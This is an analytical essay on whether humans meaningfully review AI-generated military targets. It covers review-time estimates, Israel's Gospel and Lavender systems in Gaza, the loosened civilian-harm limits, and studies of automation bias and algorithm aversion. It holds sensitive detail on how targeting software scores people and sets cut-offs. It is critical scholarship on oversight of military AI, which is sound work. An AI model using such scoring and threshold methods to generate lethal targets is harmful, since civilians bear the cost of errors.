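The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, puts the upper limit for human review in the opening hours at 48 seconds per target, based on about 900 strikes in 12 hours. This assumes that one person reviewed each target in turn during the bombing. But analysts work in parallel, and they can start reviewing buildings days or weeks earlier.

The formula for review time also includes the number of reviewers, which is not public. The following figures therefore show what review time would be for the first 1,000 targets under different assumptions.

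| Assumed reviewers and working time | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| One desk, staffed for the 24 hours of the strikes | 1.4 |
| Fifty analysts, two 12-hour days before the strikes | 72 |
| One three-star commander, two 12-hour days before the strikes | 1.4 |
| One three-star commander, two hours a day for four weeks | 3.4 |

Fifty analysts would have had enough time to compare new images with old ones, and they could have kept up the same pace afterwards, at an average of 500 targets a day. If a second analyst had to examine each target, each analyst would still have had 36 minutes per target. So the first day's total does not prove that careful vetting was impossible.

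Commanders' time is harder to increase than analysts' time, because few officers hold three stars. With one to three minutes, a commander can read a summary and ask about an occasional case, but she cannot study the imagery behind a thousand targets. Several commanders may have shared the work, and they may have approved similar targets in groups to save time for sensitive ones. Even then, most approvals would have depended on earlier vetting by staff. A target that nobody vetted again got no review time, however many analysts were on duty.

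### Ammunition and air tasking

In *Beyond Targeting*, CSET's Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the armed forces use such software too narrowly, and that gains as large as those of the XVIII Airborne Corps are possible wherever staff have to gather scattered data before deciding. Their two examples are proposals for tools that do not yet exist.

One is the supply of ammunition. Artillery that finds targets faster also runs out of shells faster. Planners currently coordinate deliveries by voice, email and chat, using stock reports reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Software that tracked stocks, lorries and routes could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send.

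The other is planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours from guidance to execution. Planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a qualified crew and often a tanker for refuelling. Changing one mission can upset many others, so they lock the target list 36 hours before the day's flying begins. A program like those that parcel companies use could work out a new schedule in minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect this stage, including human review and corrections, to take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. They also expect fewer accidents. Staff currently keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and a mismatch between versions, which can easily occur, can endanger civilians or friendly troops. The main obstacle is access to data. For instance, often only the squadron's own files record whether a particular pilot may fire a particular missile.

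Logistics is an attractive use of advisory AI. A stock figure is much easier to check than a label on a half-hidden vehicle, because someone can count the shells in the depot, and a wrong delivery plan rarely kills civilians directly. Software that handles scheduling could also leave officers more time to judge targets.

But both tools would also let a force attack more targets. Shortages of shells and a three-day planning cycle limit how many it can strike, and once those limits loosen, reviewers may receive more recommendations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recognise part of this danger. They warn that leaders who watch the software work may underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgements still need, and that officers may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done so. They also say that faster processes rarely bring much improvement unless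 forces change who decides and who validates. Their three main recommendations are to open up the data, copy the corps's way of developing software, and try the tools in real operations. None sets a minimum number of reviewers or length of review.

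## Approving targets in large numbers: Israel's systems in Gaza

By its own count, the Israeli military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, or about 430 a day. That rate is not far below the American average in the first days of the Iran war. The Gaza war followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed. Several Israeli officers who helped choose targets have described the work to journalists. Their accounts bear on the last of the four conditions, whether a reviewer is free in practice to refuse.

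### What Gospel and Lavender do

Israeli intelligence has long kept a target bank that lists the exact locations of tunnels, rocket launchers and people. According to a Washington Post investigation from late 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza. "Once the machine was activated," he said, it produced 100 a day.

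Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other objects to attack. It combines the output of hundreds of algorithms. One of them searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas uses to hide its digging when it buries a rocket. A former officer told the Post that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it first used Gospel in an operation in 2021.

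Lavender assesses people. According to media reports described by the Lieber Institute, developers trained it on labelled data about members of Hamas. It looks for similar patterns in the rest of the population and scores each Palestinian from 1 to 100 on the probability of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise the score, and so can frequent changes of phone number and address. Many civilians will change both in a war that drives families from their homes. Another program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracks people on Lavender's list and alerts staff when they enter their family home.

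Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a list of targets. Sylvia (2025) points out that even with accurate software, a low cut-off could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 5% are civilians, and another 27,000 score between 70 and 90, of whom 12% are civilians. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 would raise the number of civilians on the list from 500 to 3,740 before any reviewer approved a target.

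### What the reviewers checked

For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of the report, staff checked samples from the list by hand for about two weeks and stopped after a sample came out 90% correct. The IDF calls such reports completely false. It published a description of its procedure in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026.

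| Question | Abraham | Washington Post | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A system that marks suspected militants as targets | A program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant | A database that organises existing intelligence |
| Check before approval | Whether the person was male | Two human sources, later one; at times only whether the person was male, or nothing | An analyst's own examination, then an intelligence officer's approval |
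| Time per target | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | Not stated |
| Errors | About 10% | One audit found language software less accurate than an officer | The tools reduce the risk of errors |

Parts of both accounts could be true, because the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile them by suggesting that the military may have meant Lavender as a store of intelligence but used it in practice as a "validation tool". Other claims are incompatible. Abraham reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, whereas the IDF says that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database. On the day Abraham's report appeared, the IDF also denied using AI to designate people as targets, according to The Washington Times (2024), but three people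 later described the scores to the Post.

The widely cited figure of 20 seconds comes from a single officer, and the Post's range of three minutes to five hours suggests that practice varied. Both investigations found that reviewers sometimes checked only the person's sex, so that claim is better supported. It is also more damaging, because that check catches a mistake only if the person is a woman. A civilian man flagged for his contacts would still be approved as a target, even if the reviewer took an hour.

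If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. That figure depends on whom the army counted as a militant, and it is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A shortage of staff does not explain such short reviews. The Post puts the target centre's staff at about 300 soldiers. If all of them had worked eight hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list and finished in about 15 days. At 20 seconds a name, they would have finished in 41 minutes. Many of them had other work, so spending an hour on each name might have taken months. But most of these people were at home when the army attacked them, and the army largely chose the speed of its campaign.

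Nearly all the officers are anonymous, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Abraham says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three witnesses for a claim that rests on testimony alone. Israeli law also required him to submit his articles to a military censor, who can delete passages. The IDF's account quotes procedures but gives no figures on how staff applied them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded in mid-2024 that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the systems, and Sylvia noted a year later that the IDF had still not granted that access.

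### The orders behind the approvals

In December 2024 the New York Times gave more weight to commanders' orders. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select and vet targets, according to Country News. They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 a senior command gave mid-ranking officers wide authority to attack thousands of locations. These included low-ranking Hamas members whom the army had not treated as high-value targets in earlier operations, Ynet reports. Officers could approve attacks that put up to 20 civilians at risk, according to Reuters' summary, *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said it had kept to the law. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes in October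 2023 that each killed at least 15 people.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was "because human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning. The later reporting supports much of this. But the rules and the software are hard to separate, because people set Lavender's cut-off and the software applies it.

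In 2026 the two sides still disagree sharply. The IDF's October update repeats that an analyst assesses every target and a commander approves every attack. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), a September interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, presents an analysis concluding that Lavender breaches humanitarian law. The two sides now disagree less about the rules for civilian harm, which the military admits it changed, than about what reviewers did with the names Lavender produced.

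### What it costs to refuse

A reviewer's freedom to reject targets depends on what her superiors want. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay that calls the war a genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Each target a reviewer rejected would have kept down a number that the prime minister wanted to raise. An officer quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues said "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

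Suppose a reviewer receives 50 recommendations a day and doubts ten of them. She can approve those ten just by signing, but if she refuses them, she has to give reasons for each one and will finish the day with fewer targets than the officer at the next desk. Her superiors can trace the decision to her if she wrongly refuses a militant who later kills soldiers, but quite possibly nobody will ever find out if she wrongly approves a civilian as a target.

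Rank also makes it harder for a junior officer to reject a name. Once commanders have approved Lavender's list as a whole, rejecting a name means questioning their decision as well as the software's output. In Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed these tools, low-ranking analysts used to be able to bypass their superiors and warn senior commanders directly. Former commanders told the Post that the focus on technology had weakened this culture, and three people said the unit had removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. Reports to senior commanders also did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so commanders could not tell which recommendations needed closer scrutiny.

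A permissive limit on civilian deaths takes away a reviewer's best argument against an attack, which is that the rules forbid it. If the limit is 20 and an attack is expected to kill 12 civilians along with one junior militant, she can object only by saying that her own judgement is stricter than her commanders'.

One soldier told the Post about software that estimated how many people remained in some 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It compared the number of mobile phones in a district with the number of residents and showed green for an occupancy of 25% or less, which was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. At that threshold, a building with forty residents could still have ten people inside. A district that is three-quarters empty can also contain a full building, and small children have no phones. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza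 relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The soldier thought the analysis far too simple, but an officer who objected to a green rating would have had no better estimate to offer.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers. Reviewers who are sceptical of the software may still approve a target because of the consequences of refusing.

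The evidence from Gaza shows the incentives to approve targets more clearly than what happened to officers who refused. The rate at which reviewers rejected Lavender's names would help a great deal, but the IDF's statement does not include it. If 10% of the names were wrong and reviewers were able and free to reject them, the rejection rate should have been around 10% or higher. A rate near zero would suggest that the approvals were a formality, though it would not show whether reviewers lacked the freedom, the time or the means to check.

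### Whether AI was necessary

Netanyahu's answer to Halevi casts doubt on how much the software mattered. He said "I don't care about targets" and told Halevi to bring down buildings, which a government can do without a list of targets. The order that relaxed the limits also came on the first day, when the army was still working through targets that analysts had collected over years.

AI mattered more once those targets ran low. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that Gospel refilled the target bank and let the campaign continue without interruption. In the +972 Magazine interview, Abraham argues that the army could not have marked tens of thousands of people without Lavender, because at the start it did not know who belonged to Hamas. Ben Daniel goes further and says that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, which is too strong because unaimed bombing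 can also kill very many people.

As a rough comparison, the army attacked fewer than half as many targets in 51 days of the 2014 war as in the first 35 days of this one, or under 150 a day against 430. The daily rate roughly tripled, and AI may explain much of that increase. The limits on civilian deaths changed even more. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, puts it at about 15 for a low-level militant in this war. Because these ratios are limits rather than averages, multiplying them by the number of attacks would not give a death toll. But they make it unlikely that the software was the main cause of the deaths in each attack.

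Without AI, the army would probably have attacked fewer junior militants in their homes. It might instead have bombed more areas indiscriminately, or checked more carefully. The soldier who described the occupancy software said the military might previously have telephoned residents to see if they were home, which takes far longer but gives a better answer.

### Lawful attacks and the loss of restraint

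Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, make an argument about AI and mass targeting that would apply even if the IDF's reviewers had followed every rule when using Lavender.

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
2. Limited capacity to find and process targets has kept armed forces from attacking many of them.
3. AI removes that limit.

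Therefore destruction can grow greatly without a single unlawful decision.

The claim about the law is sound, because the law forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and leaves commanders free not to carry out the rest. Shany and Shereshevsky observe in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* that the debate about autonomous weapons has focused on whether they can obey the law. But a weapon or a military staff could obey the law and still attack every target it allows.

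Limited capacity is only one reason for restraint. Armed forces also spare lawful targets for moral and practical reasons, as Shereshevsky says, and these can remain when technology changes. For example, a force that wants to govern a city after the fighting has reason to leave its bridges standing. Limits on capacity matter most where hostility has weakened the other reasons, so Shereshevsky worries most about wars between bitter enemies.

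To show what AI changes, Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. The AI system would reach the human process's yearly total in two days and produce 18,250 targets in a year. If each attack is expected to kill one civilian, and the military advantage justifies that loss every time, the human process would lead to 100 civilian deaths and the AI system to 18,250, with no unlawful attack in either case.

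Kochavi's figures for Gaza, which imply an even bigger jump from 50 a year to 36,500, count new entries in a target bank rather than attacks. The army attacked thousands of targets in 2014 without Gospel. Finding targets faster does not supply the bombs and aircraft to attack them, and even a very fast system eventually runs out of lawful targets. AI therefore eases only one of several limits on attacks, so attacks will usually increase much less than recommendations. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory, not as an empirical finding.

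Even in this weaker form, the argument shows a gap in the case for advisory-only AI. A reviewer with an hour for each target, good evidence and complete freedom to refuse could judge each attack correctly without judging whether there should be 18,250 of them. Somebody higher up would have to judge that, and the rule that a human approves each attack does not require anyone to.

Shereshevsky and Shany discuss several responses, including a stricter rule of proportionality for attacks that rely on AI decision support. The law could presume such an attack illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such attacks only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that states would have to agree on what a high-value target is. Defenders might also place more of their fighters among civilians to push the expected harm above the threshold. The rule would also be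 hard to enforce, because a court could not tell which attacks it covered if an army's reports did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones.

One version of the remedy, a threshold for civilian deaths, limits the harm from each attack but not the number of attacks. With a threshold of one civilian, 50 attacks a day could still kill 18,250 civilians in a year, while 100 attacks in total with a threshold of 20 could kill at most 2,000. The other version, restricting AI-assisted attacks to high-value targets, directly limits the number of attacks, so armed forces would probably resist it more.

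Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI, or would still attack as many targets as their staffs could process. The cabinet account supports the second possibility for Israel. If that account is right, a rule about AI would save fewer lives than the arithmetic suggests, and limits on civilian harm would have to apply to every attack, however the army found the target.

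AI might still have made the campaign easier to carry out. Ben Daniel argues that it made mass bombing look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. Abraham found that many of the officers he interviewed, especially those on the political centre-left, needed a military objective for each attack and would accept great harm to civilians once they had one. This is one reporter's impression of the people who agreed to talk to him. If it is accurate, such officers might have refused an order to flatten a district but approved much the same destruction when it was divided into several hundred individual targets.

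## Trusting the machine too much or too little

The third condition is the means to check, because a reviewer who is free to refuse a target still needs some way to tell which targets to refuse. Two American air-defence crews, one in 1988 and one in 2003, shot down the wrong aircraft. Their computers were far simpler than today's, but researchers still test for much the same mistakes.

### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

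On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado flying straight at them and identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. They sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

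The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew trusted the machine too much, but they also had little to check it against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that could have helped. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had covered generic threats, with little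 on false alarms. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it had to cover models from around the world. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The two inquiries are compatible, since trusting the system was part of the procedure.

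In the same war, Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18 that it had classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, criticised a "largely automatic" way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky.

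Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. In the other nine, which were against missiles, trusting the system served the crews well. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Crews who doubted every alarm might have let some of those missiles through.

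The USS *Vincennes* looks like an example of the opposite error, trusting the machine too little, although accounts conflict. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. French and Lindsay instead describe a crew that accepted the wrong label, "fighter". Both accounts could be partly right if the ship had correct data about the flight, such as its civilian signals, but a wrong label for it.

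On either account, the crew failed to use correct information that was available to them. It is less clear that they rejected it because it came from a computer, since people under extreme stress can also ignore what other people tell them. The *Vincennes* is therefore good evidence that a crew in a hurry can fail to use correct data, but weak evidence that soldiers distrust machines.

### Following wrong advice

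Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known it was wrong. The Patriot case fits this only in part, because the crew's main way of finding out was to wait. Psychologists also count errors of omission as automation bias, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no alert. These resemble cases where a commander overlooks an option because it never appeared on the screen.

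*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, mentions among the possible causes of the bias the mind's habit of saving effort and what it calls moral buffering, in which someone who defers to a machine can share the guilt with the machine and whoever bought it if things go wrong. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to prevent mistakes.

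Good software can also make people less careful. A research review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that people made significantly more errors from trusting automation too much when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and a wary reviewer catches 5 of them, so 5 get through. If a better program makes only 5 errors, but the reviewer relaxes and catches just 1, 4 still get through.

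In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin measured how often future officers follow wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet identified ten aircraft under a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the first answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

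In the five easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the picture. Civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. These rates still leave out people who had already made the same mistake before the AI confirmed it.

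Some of the civilians may have been unable to check for themselves because they could not read a wing tip, even one in plain view. In the practice rounds, civilians gave the right answer 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two options, while cadets were right 77% of the time. But skill does not seem to explain the whole gap, because a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also knew more about AI and were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. The experiment cannot separate the effect of their training from other differences, including the three years between the surveys.

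The paper is inconsistent about how often participants changed their answers at all. Its tables give 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, but its text gives 11.6% and 6.5%, and the researchers do not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either set.

### Rejecting right advice

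Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes of a decision rose, and few decisions have higher stakes than an attack. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars largely ignore this tendency and often assume that officers will defer to software.

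The West Point study's high figures for rejecting right advice probably measure something other than aversion. It reports that civilians rejected right advice in 45.1% of the easier rounds and cadets in 44.4%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These percentages are based on totals of 1,592 rounds for civilians and 516 for cadets, which are about as large as the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, civilians received right advice in about 800 rounds and cadets in about 260. The study counts 718 and 229 rejections, so each group would have rejected right advice about 90% of the time.

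The cadets appeared to reject right advice nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe because they could do the task fairly well. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer, received advice that agreed with it and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore useful evidence on automation bias but provides very little evidence on algorithm aversion.

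Better evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a plan for participants to assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The researchers found no automation bias. They call the evidence of aversion to AI strong in their abstract, which the security expert Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

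The comparison shows that the source of advice affects how willing people are to approve it, but not whether they would notice a wrong target. Perhaps an officer should refuse a strike that would kill many civilians, whoever recommends it. If so, the participants who trusted a human analyst were wrong to approve the strike, and those who distrusted the AI were right to refuse it, though perhaps for a poor reason.

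In the accounts from Gaza, officers of the same armed forces described pressure to approve names and said they did so within seconds. Participants in an experiment don't face that pressure, and they may take more care because researchers are watching. These differences may explain the apparent conflict between the accounts and these results.

Officer cadets in Australia seem to have paid little attention to the AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked them to imagine controlling a remote gun that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared and produced an object. The cadet could click a mouse to shoot, or hold fire. The researchers varied the object, the stranger's clothing or sex, and whether an AI label on the screen was right, wrong or missing. The labels made no significant difference for the 54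 cadets who saw clear clips. The researchers suspected the clips were too easy, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets, but again found no significant difference.

This is not reassuring, because the cadets did not do well without the labels. They decided correctly 77.6% of the time with clear clips and 69.4% with blurred ones, and most of their mistakes came in the clips where the stranger might be holding an oddly shaped camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues estimate that a cadet who saw a person in uniform in a clear clip had a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle, but only 32% if it was the camera, which means that cadets would usually have shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented this, but in that set of clear clips cadets did no better on average with correct labels than with wrong ones. Most cadets were confident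 that they had decided correctly, even when they had not.

The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels, because half were wrong. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after noticing its first mistake. We can infer little from this about how they would treat a system that is right 95% of the time. The experiment was also small enough to miss sizeable effects. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude more cautiously that such labels have little influence when people feel confident in what they see.

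### Explanations and claims of testing

If people can trust software too much or too little, it matters whether the things that change their trust also help them recognise errors. The West Point researchers told participants either that an adviser had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from a tested adviser and in 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. It made almost no difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The civilians hardly reacted to either distinction.

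The researchers regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Testing is a better reason to trust an adviser than whether it is a machine, but in this experiment the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others, because chance determined whether their advice was right. The cadets relied on a claim of testing that they could not verify. An officer who hears from a contractor that a system has passed extensive tests is in a similar position unless she can see what the tests covered. Patriot's labels worked well against ballistic missiles, but that did not guarantee they would work when many friendly aircraft were flying.

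Shereshevsky reports that, in the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap in how people treated intelligence from AI and from human analysts. The more cautious wording in the abstract is that explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. This is promising because an explanation gives a reviewer something to compare with other evidence. But closing the gap is an improvement only if the AI's advice deserves as much trust as the analysts', since an explanation that made wrong recommendations equally persuasive would also close it.

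*What is Human in Judgment?* cites findings that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently. Suppose the software tells the brigade commander that the vehicle at the edge of the wood is a howitzer because it has tracks and a long barrel. That sounds convincing, but if the software also marks the "barrel" in the drone picture, she or an analyst can zoom in and may see that it is a combine harvester's grain-unloading pipe.

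### Ten seconds on the clock

The West Point experiment used short time limits throughout, so it cannot show what the cadets would have done with more time. The best recent direct comparison comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later when they could see an AI's estimates. In each round, they assessed half the images with a 10-second countdown.

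The AI helped on average. Without a countdown, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With a ten-second countdown, the figures were 15.3 and 12.2, so experts who had the AI but little time were slightly more accurate than experts who worked alone with no time limit. This is a strong point in favour of decision support, since a commander who cannot get more time may judge better with software, even if she sometimes relies on it too much.

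The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a clinical threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a certain kind of DNA analysis. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, an expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold when the expert worked alone but moved to the wrong side after wrong advice from the AI. In 29 assessments, correct advice moved a wrong estimate to the correct side. The advice therefore moved estimates to the wrong side slightly more often than to the correct side, even though it made them more accurate on average. The decision to attack is also a yes or no, so better average estimates may not always lead to better decisions.

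The countdown did not make these harmful switches more frequent, with 19 cases under it and 19 without. But the average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Chance could explain much of this difference, because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely.

Time pressure also made the experts rely on the AI more. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance was already considerable without a countdown, at 0.48, and rose to 0.54 with one. The increase was statistically significant but small. At these averages, an expert whose own estimate was 40% and who saw an AI estimate of 20% would move to about 30.4% without a countdown and 29.2% with one.

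Psychologists call this pull anchoring, and it could affect estimates of civilian harm. An officer who would have expected twelve people in a building may settle on eight after seeing the software's estimate of four. She may feel that she has corrected the software's figure, but it has still lowered her own estimate by a third.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, while those who were more confident in their AI-assisted answers relied on it more. The pathologists were also more confident with the AI than without it, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that she has checked anything. Rosbach and colleagues note that people under time pressure relied on automation more in some earlier studies and less in others. They also point out that clinical time pressure usually comes from a high caseload, which a countdown imitates poorly. An office that reviews targets all day faces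 the same kind of pressure from its caseload.

### One hundred recommendations

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong. She rejects 2 of the wrong ones and a tenth of the 95 right ones, so she approves about 88, including 3 that are wrong. Her review has some value, because all 5 errors would have passed without it. But other reviewers could reach the same approval rate in very different ways.

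| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected (of 5) | Right ones rejected (of 95) | Approved | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| The reviewer above | 2 | 9.5 | 88.5 | 3 |
| Rejects 11.5% at random | 0.6 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 4.4 |
| Finds every error but is often overcautious | 5 | 6.5 | 88.5 | 0 |
| Distrusts the software and rejects 40% at random | 2 | 38 | 60 | 3 |

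Three of these reviewers approve 88.5 recommendations on average, although one never looks at the evidence and another catches every error. An approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether anyone exercised judgement. Even if reviewers had rejected 11% of Lavender's names, that would not prove they had examined the names.

The reviewer who distrusts the software stops as many errors as the reviewer in the example, but only because she rejects so many recommendations. She cannot tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. Her reluctance may still spare civilians, since fewer attacks take place, but in air defence it could let a missile through.

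A better measure is the difference between how often a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations and how often she rejects right ones. In the example, she rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, a difference of 30 percentage points. The difference is zero for anyone who decides at random, however many recommendations they reject. Calculating it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, which researchers know because they choose the cases. In a war, a mistaken approval may come to light, as it did after the strike on the school in Minab, but a force will often never learn whether a target it spared was valid.

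### A full shift in a real war

The experiments were much shorter than a working day. The West Point cadets identified ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, the Australian cadets watched their 12 clips in a session of about 20 minutes, and the pathologists assessed 20 images in each round. Each of the ten reviewers in the invented office, which handles 960 recommendations a day, would have 96 to review. None of these studies shows how carefully a person examines the ninetieth recommendation. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their cadets never got tired, whereas real situations can last for hours. Fatigue would probably lead to more automatic approvals, because agreeing usually takes less effort than checking, but these experiments did not test that.

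The advice in the experiments was also wrong much more often than an armed force would accept from a working system. At West Point, about half of it was wrong. A reviewer whose software is wrong one time in twenty may see many good recommendations in a row before a bad one. If consistently accurate automation makes people less careful, the cadets' rate of 8.3% may be too optimistic for that reviewer.

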